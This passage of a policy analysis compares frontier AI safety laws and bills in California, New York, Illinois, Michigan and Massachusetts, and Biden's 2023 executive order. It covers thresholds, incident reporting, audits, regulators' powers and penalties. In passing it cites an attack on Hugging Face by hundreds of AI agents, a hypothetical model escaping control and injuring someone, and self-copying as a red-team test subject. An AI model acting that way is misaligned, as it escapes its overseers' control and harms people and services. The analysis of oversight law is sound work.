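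### Choices for the officials carrying out SB 53

In the meantime, state offices have to make the existing law work. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, published eight days before the governor's recommendations, identifies three early choices: which companies the policies should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how to triage information about incidents. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who served on its advisory group, now works at OpenAI. The contributors bring practical knowledge to the report, but some of them now work for companies that the law regulates.

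The law gives officials a different degree of control over each choice. The Department of Technology can only advise on whom the law covers, but legislators with little technical staff may find it easier to adopt the department's figures than to produce their own. Developers with more resources may also argue for definitions that include their smaller competitors.

No official has the job of deciding how detailed a framework must be. The attorney general could influence the level of detail by suing over a vague framework or by saying publicly what the office considers compliant. Developers might treat such a statement as a rule even though the statute gives it no legal force. Requiring more detail would make frameworks easier to check but could discourage companies from making ambitious commitments they might later break.

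The Office of Emergency Services has the most discretion in handling incidents. It must review every report from a developer, but it chooses which reports from the public to read and whether to pass anything to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027. So few companies are above the threshold that even a short description of an unusual incident could reveal which one was involved. If the office publishes very little to keep companies anonymous, the public will have no good way to tell whether it is overlooking serious incidents.

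## New York's RAISE Act: from a release ban to a supervising office

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. The version that takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the ban, copies most of California's SB 53, and creates a state office to supervise the largest developers. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the act.

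The RAISE Act has two versions because of a New York custom. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the state's governors can negotiate "chapter amendments" to a bill that the legislature has already passed. According to City & State (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53, and legislators won a few changes to strengthen it. Hochul signed the June text on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature replace it. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The June text was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so, read literally, it was in force for about a week in March.

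Some summaries describe rules that the act does not contain. Jones Walker, a law firm, lists the unauthorised use of a model as a reportable incident, which it was only in the June text, and describes whistleblower protections that appear in neither version. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that developers would be liable for cyberattacks that their systems enabled, but neither version makes developers pay for damage as such or lets victims sue under the act.

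### The June 2025 bill

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Only the final training run counted towards the cost, not failed ones. The bill required developers to calculate the cost using "average published market prices of cloud compute", which suggests advertised rates rather than the lower rates customers pay. At either rate, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost well over $100 million in October 2026, so the compute threshold alone would have determined which new models the bill covered.

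The bill also covered models that developers made by knowledge distillation, which uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled model counted if its training cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, under 4 percent of the main threshold. Covering distilled models partly addressed Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored small but capable models.

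The distillation clause was unlikely to affect startups, because the duties applied only to a "large developer" that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A firm that spent $6 million on each distilled model would have had to train 17 of them to pass that threshold.

The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The definition had no catch-all for other grave harms. Harm that a person caused by using the model counted only if that person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of what the developer did. A terrorist attack may be foreseeable without being probable, so a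 company could have argued that most deliberate misuse fell outside the definition.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and publish a safety framework, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put appropriate safeguards in place. "Deploy" included using a model internally for anything other than development, evaluation or legal compliance. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could demand the framework with almost nothing redacted.

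The bill also banned large developers from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". SB 1047 had a similar ban, but New York's bill did not include its list of factors for courts to weigh or its requirement that an agency write guidance.

This omission matters because reasonableness is harder to judge for a whole release than for a single precaution. Suppose a model would bring its developer and customers $2 billion in benefits, and experts estimate a 0.1 to 1 percent chance that it enables a $1 billion attack. The expected loss is between $1 million and $10 million, so a simple cost-benefit comparison favours release. But a judge might refuse to weigh commercial benefits against a 1 percent chance of a hundred deaths, and the bill did not specify whether those benefits counted.

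The attorney general could have sued over any violation, even one that had caused no harm, and sought an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. SB 1047 as vetoed allowed injunctions on similar terms but reserved fines for violations that had hurt someone or posed an imminent risk. New York's bill created no regulator and gave no agency power to write rules. It left almost all discretion to the attorney general, who could have decided that a model was too dangerous and asked a judge to keep it off the market.

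### Objections to the release ban

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2025 that the bill's key definitions were broad and unclear. He also warned that fines of millions of dollars for minor, technical breaches would endanger smaller companies. Gounardes replied that the bill was not meant for small companies, and the $100 million spending test supports him.

Clark's complaint about minor breaches is more convincing. A company that kept incomplete test records could have faced a fine of up to $10 million, although the amount had to reflect the severity of the violation.

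Other opponents predicted that companies would withhold their models from New York. Bores answered that companies would have no economic reason to. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags. The comparison supports safety law in general better than this ban, because regulators can specify how a seatbelt must perform in a crash test, but there is no agreed test for whether a model is unreasonably dangerous.

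Hochul made much the same criticism when she signed the bill, writing in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) offered the more political explanation that SB 53's approach seemed less likely to provoke the industry. Both explanations are plausible. A lack of specificity is a good reason to remove or rewrite the release ban, but it does not explain why the negotiators also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent.

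### What the final law takes from California

The New York State Senate (2026) text repeals and replaces the June version. It adopts SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds, its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and its requirement that large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it. It drops the release ban, the distillation test, the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place, and the attorney general's right to demand a nearly complete framework.

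The RAISE Act no longer contains its own ban on releasing dangerous models. A company can release a model that the attorney general considers too dangerous, provided that it files and publishes the required documents, makes no false statements about the risk and follows its own framework. If the company commits in that framework to withholding any model that crosses a certain danger threshold, releasing such a model is a violation.

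The two states' laws still differ in some details. New York left out SB 53's whistleblower protections, probably because other New York law may already cover such employees, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer. It exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state and Empire AI, a research computing consortium. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. That limit excludes few commercial models, since a model that New Yorkers can use presumably operates partly in the state.

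Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Hochul likewise presented the law as a common benchmark for the leading technology states. Bores said at the signing that it had raised the floor for AI safety legislation. New York's additions do raise it, but the floor is much lower than the one Bores and Gounardes first proposed.

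### An office in the Department of Financial Services

The largest addition is an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office reports to the department's superintendent, whom the governor appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss. Unlike the agency in SB 1047, the office does not need an independent board to approve its decisions.

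The state calls the office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The National Law Review described its planned role as digital safety and technology governance in general, which is much broader than frontier models.

No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paying a share of DIGIT's costs. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, contact people and main owners. A privately held company must list anyone who owns at least 5 percent, or did so in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50 percent or more. Companies must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the information changes materially or a model changes hands.

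This requirement resembles a licence, because a company cannot lawfully operate without the statement. But the act gives DIGIT no power to reject a company or to make approval depend on a model's safety. It is uncertain how much information DIGIT can demand, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". An ambitious official could try to use the form to collect safety data. New York's State Administrative Procedure Act exempts forms from the rulemaking process only if they are merely explanatory, so a company could challenge a form that created new duties.

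After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or correct false information. A full year of fines totals $365,000, or 0.07 percent of revenue for a company that barely counts as large. A company that doesn't file a statement probably also faces the attorney general's much larger penalties for failing to submit a required document.

The act divides DIGIT's costs among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares" but does not specify the basis for those shares. If four companies split a $6 million cost equally, each would pay $1.5 million. If the department split it in proportion to revenue, a company with two-thirds of the combined revenue would pay $4 million. The fees may cover only the cost of administering the RAISE Act, including indirect costs. Since DIGIT also has other work, someone must decide how much of its rent and its director's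 salary counts toward that cost.

The argument that a fee-funded regulator expands its role therefore applies more directly to New York than to California, where SB 53 gave the work to existing agencies and charged developers no fees. But DIGIT cannot increase the number of companies that pay, because the statute sets the compute and revenue thresholds and the office can only recommend changes to them.

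### What the rulemaking clause allows

SB 53 lets no agency add to developers' duties, but New York's act authorises DIGIT to "adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency". The act's examples include information after a critical safety incident, plans for sharing, and "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office".

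That last example could restore a power legislators had removed. The June bill would have let the attorney general demand a developer's unredacted framework. Developers already have to publish a redacted version, so sending DIGIT the same document would achieve little. The clause makes more sense if the office can require the full version.

DIGIT could also issue a regulation requiring developers to report near misses, whereas California would need a new statute. The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents running on OpenAI models would probably fall outside New York's definition of a critical safety incident for the same reason that it fell outside California's. It would probably have met the June bill's broader definition, which, like SB 1047's, included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

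Alston & Bird, another law firm, reads the department's authority more broadly, as covering "rules and setting standards for frontier AI model safety". The clause does not support this reading, because the additional requirements it describes all concern information that a company must report or publish. DIGIT could ask what safeguards a model has, but the clause does not authorise it to require a particular safeguard, forbid a release or order a shutdown.

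The line between information and conduct will sometimes be hard to draw. If DIGIT required every developer to publish its score on a particular bioweapons test, it would be asking for information, but a company that had never run the test would have to run it. A company might also drop a risky feature to avoid publishing a bad result.

The clause does not list forbidden rules, so the limits come mostly from general law. A regulation cannot contradict the statute, so it could not lower the compute threshold. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The court noted that legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on such restrictions. A regulation that revived the release ban would be at least as vulnerable, because legislators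 passed the ban and then repealed it.

DIGIT has more discretion where the act is unclear. It could, for instance, define "loss of control" or decide whether failed training runs count towards 10^26 operations. New York courts tend to defer to an agency when a question depends on its technical expertise, but not when it depends only on what the statute's words mean. They would have more reason to defer to DIGIT on how to count operations than on whether the act lets it regulate safeguards.

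The department's history gives some idea of how it might use the clause. In 2017 it issued a cybersecurity regulation for the financial companies it supervises, and in 2023 it added duties, including a requirement to report ransom payments within 24 hours. Jones Walker notes its reputation for aggressive enforcement. The 2023 additions show that the department is willing to extend its own rules, although it had broader powers over those companies than it has over AI developers.

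A new regulation normally needs public notice and at least 60 days for comment, and a court can overturn one that is arbitrary or goes beyond the statute. Those safeguards apply only when DIGIT writes rules, not when it makes informal requests. A company that expects to deal with DIGIT for years may find it easier to comply with such a request than to argue.

### Reports within 72 hours

Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If engineers find convincing evidence on Monday morning that a model escaped control and injured someone, the report is due by Thursday morning even if the investigation has barely started, though the developer can amend it later. An imminent risk of death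 or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours, as in California.

As in California, large developers must also send the state summaries every three months of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, but they need DIGIT's agreement to follow a different schedule.

DIGIT may pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing them with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help states that lack an office of their own, but it could weaken confidentiality because the act exempts the reports only from New York's public records law. DIGIT would need an agreement with each recipient or have to rely on that state's exemptions.

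From January 2028, DIGIT must publish a yearly report that anonymises information about incidents. The report may also include "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety", with exceptions for trade secrets, security and similar concerns. This clause doesn't prevent DIGIT from naming a company whose framework it considers weak. Such public criticism could affect customers and investors more than a small fine would, and the company would have no hearing first.

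### Penalties, and a possible route to an injunction

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one. For five violations, the maximum is $13 million in New York, compared with $5 million in California and $130 million under the June bill. This assumes that several violations in one lawsuit count as subsequent to each other, which the act does not settle. A company could argue that the $3 million maximum applies only after a court has found a first violation.

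The final text omits the June bill's injunction clause. But New York's Executive Law already lets the attorney general seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly or persistently breaks the law, and the RAISE Act preserves remedies under other laws. A company that repeatedly violated its own framework could therefore face a court order as well as fines. The attorney general would have to show repeated violations of a legal duty, and the act no longer includes a duty to avoid unreasonable risk.

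The table compares the two versions.

| Question | June 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change what is covered? | Only the legislature | Only the legislature, though DIGIT can recommend changes and interpret unclear terms |
| Who can add to the duties? | No agency, but "unreasonable risk" left the main duty open | DIGIT, by regulation, mainly for reporting and publication |
| How open are the definitions of harm? | At least 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, by two listed routes | California's definition, with no catch-all |
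| When can officials go to court, and for what? | Before any harm, for up to $10 million, then $30 million, or an injunction | Before any harm, for up to $1 million, then $3 million; an injunction only through other laws |
| What procedure and review bind them? | A court decides | A court decides on the attorney general's penalties; DIGIT needs public comment for regulations and a hearing for daily fines |

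Officials can no longer argue in court that a release is too risky, but a permanent supervising office can keep changing what developers must disclose. For a company about to release a model, the final law is much less threatening, because a mistaken demand for information does far less harm than a mistaken ban. Over several years the difference is smaller, because the attorney general would have had to prove each case under the June bill, while a DIGIT regulation binds every large developer until someone persuades a court to overturn it.

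Industry opinion suggests that companies prefer this arrangement. Tech:NYC (2026) called the proposal for DIGIT "forward-thinking" and expected it to provide a clear and consistent framework. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The same reasoning supports giving an agency some power to update what companies report, since a fixed list of disclosures can also go out of date.

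### Preparing for January 2027

New York is still building the institutions that will carry out the law. By September 21, the state had hired Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, as DIGIT's deputy director (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November, DIGIT had opened registration (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), and large developers have until January 1 to register.

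Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that the unit would lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, supply technical expertise to other investigations and develop policy proposals. The unit will also enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images, so it will have to divide its attention between frontier developers and more common complaints.

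Neither Spangler nor StateScoop mentions a proposed regulation. The rulemaking clause does not take effect until January 1, so developers will probably have only the statutory duties to follow at first.

Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that either state has the capacity to enforce its law, and note that neither law explains how officials should analyse the reports they receive. If DIGIT lacks expertise, it could become passive or demand more documents than it can understand. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reported that Hochul established a research centre on November 10 to examine whether AI systems are safe and whether people can manipulate them. Its researchers could help if DIGIT consults them.

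At the September press conference, Hochul said the state could look into further safeguards, such as a "kill switch" for AI models, and defended the RAISE Act as necessary "to ensure technological progress does not come at our own peril". Wilson (2026), in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, reported on November 24 that Hochul would make AI regulation a key topic of her next annual address to the legislature. DIGIT could ask companies to describe how they would shut a model down, but requiring them to build a kill switch would almost certainly take another statute.

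## Illinois's law and the bills in Michigan and Massachusetts

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. It was the first state to make large developers hire an outside auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts would also require audits, and the Massachusetts bill would have outsiders judge the models as well as the paperwork. Audits seem to avoid the dispute over how much power officials should have, because someone with technical skill checks the company and no official has to decide what is safe.

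### What Illinois copied and what it added

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its compute and revenue thresholds from California's SB 53, along with its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It also copies California's main duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal use. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), most provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties take effect a year later.

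The extra year may protect companies less than it seems to. The penalty clause already covers a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the act defines such a framework as any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Large developers already publish such documents under California law. The attorney general could therefore argue that failing to follow one in 2027 also violates Illinois law. A company would answer that legislators clearly meant to delay all the framework provisions until 2028.

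The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, a single agency, administers the act. Like DIGIT in New York, it collects disclosure statements and fees from large developers and can impose fines of $1,000 a day. Only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties. The table shows the main differences between the three enacted laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
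|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement and fees | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Agency rulemaking | Only to accept federal reporting standards | General power to implement the act | No general power in the act |
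| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, and it has no exemption for university research like New York's. The act stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models but not other kinds of AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it more broadly, as preempting local AI regulation.

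### The five questions in Illinois

Only the legislature can change which developers the act covers, though from 2029 the emergency agency must include any recommended changes in a yearly report. The act uses California's definition of harm, which has no catch-all. The attorney general can seek penalties before any harm occurs, and a court decides whether to impose them. The act does not provide for injunctions, but it preserves remedies under other laws, so a suit like California's public nuisance case against OpenAI remains possible.

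Officials have more discretion to add to the duties. As in New York, the agency decides what information the disclosure statement must contain. Illinois's Administrative Procedure Act exempts standardised forms from the rulemaking process, so the agency could lengthen the form without inviting public comment, though it could not use the form to create new safety duties.

The agency's largest power is to relax the law. It must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that developers may follow instead of the state's rules. In California, a designated federal standard replaces only the incident-reporting rules. In Illinois, a developer that follows one is "deemed in compliance with this Act" to the extent that it meets the federal standard, so the standard could also replace the framework and audit requirements. The agency makes the designation on its website after consulting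 the attorney general.

Four conditions limit this choice, including that the federal document have reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and require independent audits. Congress has passed no such law, although CSIS noted that a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, includes private verification organisations. If Congress enacted something similar, an agency friendly to the industry could read "substantially equivalent" generously and let developers follow a weaker law.

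### What the Illinois auditor checks

Each year a large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the section on frameworks and publication. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may forbid notes or copies.

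The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the same version to the state. Officials who ask for access under the act also get a redacted report, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand an unredacted one.

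Under SB 53, outsiders can rarely tell whether a company did what it promised in its framework. The audit addresses this weakness, but it does not test whether the promises were any good, so a developer that promised very little and did it would pass.

CSIS warned that imposing legal obligations on evaluators, backed by penalties, could discourage independent researchers from doing evaluations. The penalty clause in the enacted Illinois law names only large developers, so an auditor that does a poor job does not risk a fine under the act, though it risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit under general law.

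### Michigan's bill

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced *House Bill No. 4668* in the Michigan Legislature on June 24, 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill selects developers only by how much they spend. According to CSIS, it applies to a developer that has spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all its models over the previous 12 months. A company that trained two dozen models in a year at just over $5 million each would be covered, even though none of them would have come close to 10^26 operations.

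Michigan's bill would require developers to write safety plans, protect whistleblowers and retain third-party auditors (Bloomberg Government, *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock*, 2025). They would also have to test for dangerous capabilities and adopt safeguards, according to Gander Newsroom (2025). A duty to adopt safeguards gives a court more to decide than a duty to follow one's own plan. The bill targets risks of death or serious harm to more than 100 people, or of losses that Gander Newsroom puts at $100 million and CSIS at more than $1 billion. Violators would face civil sanctions, presumably at the attorney general's request.

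The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, predicted that the bill would drive AI development out of the state, probably to Asia. California's experience gives little support to this prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed there under SB 53, although that law does not require audits.

LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service, shows that a committee reported the bill favourably on September 11, 2025. The last action it lists is a further referral a week later. In mid-2026, CSIS described the bill as not close to final approval. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the two-year session ends this month unless both chambers pass it first.

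### Massachusetts and the 120-day evaluation

Senator Barry Finegold's first bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 2630* (2025), followed SB 53 closely and, according to CSIS, left the use of outside evaluators optional. The Senate went much further on July 24, 2026, when it passed a $575.4 million economic development package with AI rules attached, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Senate's version requires a yearly compliance audit like Illinois's and a separate independent evaluation of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days.

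The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment by Senator Rush, sets out how the evaluations would work. A large developer would publish a risk report at least every 180 days, with enough evidence for "a reasonable person" to reach a similar conclusion about the danger. An outside evaluator would then get access to the company's most capable models and independently assess each type of catastrophic risk. The evaluator would also examine how far the models could automate AI research, state whether it disagreed with the company's report, and publish the results itself.

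The two timetables are poorly aligned. A developer must engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report and also complete an evaluation every 120 days. A developer that reported every 180 days would need about four evaluations a year, two after its reports and two in between, while one that reported every 120 days would need only three.

The Massachusetts attorney general would have more kinds of power than any single office in the three enacted laws. The underlying text, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178*, lets the office issue regulations for the "implementation, administration and enforcement" of the whole chapter. In New York, DIGIT writes the rules and the attorney general sues to enforce the law. But Ryan reported that Massachusetts could not use an evaluator's findings to halt AI development.

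AI companies disagree about the bill. Ryan quoted Anthropic as calling it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy team, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of models that could defend against cyberattacks. Rush's amendment does not require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would come from the work involved or from a company's reluctance to launch a model shortly before outsiders publish their evaluation of it.

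In early December the bill was still in a conference committee, which the House and Senate appointed on July 30 to reconcile their versions. The House version, which passed 148 to 2, contains no frontier AI rules. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), the bill dies unless both chambers agree by January 5, 2027. Governor Maura Healey, who did not include the AI rules in her own proposal, would also have to accept them.

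### Do auditors reduce discretion or move it?

Under both Illinois's law and the Massachusetts Senate's version, the developer chooses the auditor and will usually pay for the work. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but a company can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. For example, an auditor that earns $2 million a year from a client could lose more by reporting a first violation than the client would, because the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

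In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this conflict of interest in pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and the factories polluted less. Frontier AI auditors would be harder to check, because no instrument can measure how thorough a company's safety testing was.

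The Massachusetts bill would adopt part of that design. The attorney general would arrange public or pooled funding for evaluators if the legislature provided the money, and each evaluator would have to disclose its funding and its other work for the developer. But these remedies give officials more to decide, including how to distribute the pooled money and, if the state assigned auditors, whom to put on the list.

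The audit standard raises a similar problem. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from financial accounting, where professional bodies have spent decades writing detailed rules that frontier AI still lacks. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Until such standards exist, each Illinois auditor will largely choose its own.

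That choice matters when a framework is vague. A company might promise "extensive" expert testing for bioweapons risk and then have three biologists test the model for two days. The auditor must decide whether this was a material deviation. If the auditor approves it, the attorney general can still sue but will have to explain why a signed independent report was wrong. If the auditor objects, the attorney general has most of a case. The state's legal powers are the same either way, but a private firm makes the first and perhaps most influential judgement.

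A private firm also makes that judgement without the procedure that binds an agency. It does not have to invite public comment, and Illinois exempts any of the firm's working papers that reach the state from its public records law. A developer cannot appeal against an unfavourable report, but it can publish a rebuttal and hire another auditor. The report has smaller consequences than an agency's decision because an auditor cannot fine anyone or withdraw a model.

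The Illinois arrangement should reassure critics who fear political misuse. A hostile governor has little influence over an auditor the company selected, and the act doesn't give any official the power to accredit auditors or write their rules, which SB 1047 would have done. Auditors are more likely to be too lenient towards the companies than to be used against them.

The Massachusetts bill would have evaluators answer a much larger question, how dangerous the model is. The attorney general would set evaluators' qualifications, explore a licensing system and have the option of publishing ratings of evaluators. If only five organisations could test for bioweapons risk, disqualifying two would affect what the public learned even though no official had assessed a model. The ratings would also take into account an evaluator's record of finding "material risks or deficiencies". This would give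 evaluators an incentive to find fault, despite the opposing incentive created by their dependence on developers for work.

Under the Massachusetts bill, evaluations could begin in January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the act took effect to develop the qualification standards. Early evaluators would therefore establish many of the practices that the state later judged them by.

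### What the comparative studies can support

CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. It based this finding on the texts of nine frameworks up to June 2026: six state bills, the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and Anthropic's proposal for transparency rules. It also traced which clauses legislators dropped.

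The pattern is real, but the sample is small. Of the six state bills, only SB 1047 had definitely failed; three had become law and two were still pending. Stronger evidence comes from deleted clauses, such as New York's release ban and the audits in an earlier draft of SB 53. Illinois then enacted an audit requirement, which CSIS acknowledged. A month after the study's cut-off, the Massachusetts Senate replaced a bill that CSIS had counted among the mildest with the most demanding one in the country. If the House accepts the new bill, the study's conclusion will need revising.

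SB 1047 and New York's June 2025 bill imposed heavy duties and gave officials broad discretion, so the comparison also cannot show which feature lost them support. An audit requirement can be expensive for companies while giving officials almost no new power, and legislators have deleted some such requirements and passed one. CSIS examined what the texts required and what became of them, but not whether any of the laws made models safer.

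John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier*, an American Enterprise Institute report, covers the three enacted laws. Bailey argues for mandatory transparency mainly because of how fast AI is changing. When the report appeared in October 2026, California's law had been in force for nine months and the other two had not taken effect, so there was almost no enforcement experience with which to test his argument.

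## Biden's 2023 executive order: compulsory reporting under a defence statute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the source of the states' compute threshold, on October 30, 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on private companies only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. Biden therefore relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order required AI developers to report their training runs, security measures and test results to the Commerce Department.

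### Section 4.2 step by step

Section 4.2 of Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety". A model that met this definition was covered even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

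Companies had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any such tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, or a model's ability to copy itself.

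The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

The Commerce Secretary had to define which models and clusters were subject to reporting, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, and then update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the order set interim thresholds:

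- 10^26 operations for models in general;
- 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA;
- 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections.

The order's biological threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. At $2 per chip-hour, that much computing cost about $139,000, which a university laboratory could afford. SB 1047's $100 million floor would have excluded every model near that size, so Newsom's objection that the bill ignored small, specialised models had much less force against the federal order, at least for biology. A model trained only on DNA might not have met the order's definition of a general-purpose model, but the interim clause applied to "any model" above the threshold, so Commerce could probably have required a report anyway.

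The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold depended on how their speed was measured. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second for an H100 chip, which would put the threshold at about 50,000 chips. But Nvidia's figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. Without it, reaching the threshold would take about 100,000 chips. In the earlier example, 25,000 chips completed a run of 10^26 operations in just under four months, so a company could have trained a reportable model on a cluster too small to report.

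Section 4.2 also dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies. Biden based this part on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on an existing national emergency over cyberattacks. Commerce was to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with such attacks. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities and keep records of names, payment methods and internet addresses. Commerce could decide which models counted, and could exempt providers from the identity checks for particular resellers. SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to run similar checks on domestic customers as well as foreign ones.

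### The rule Commerce proposed

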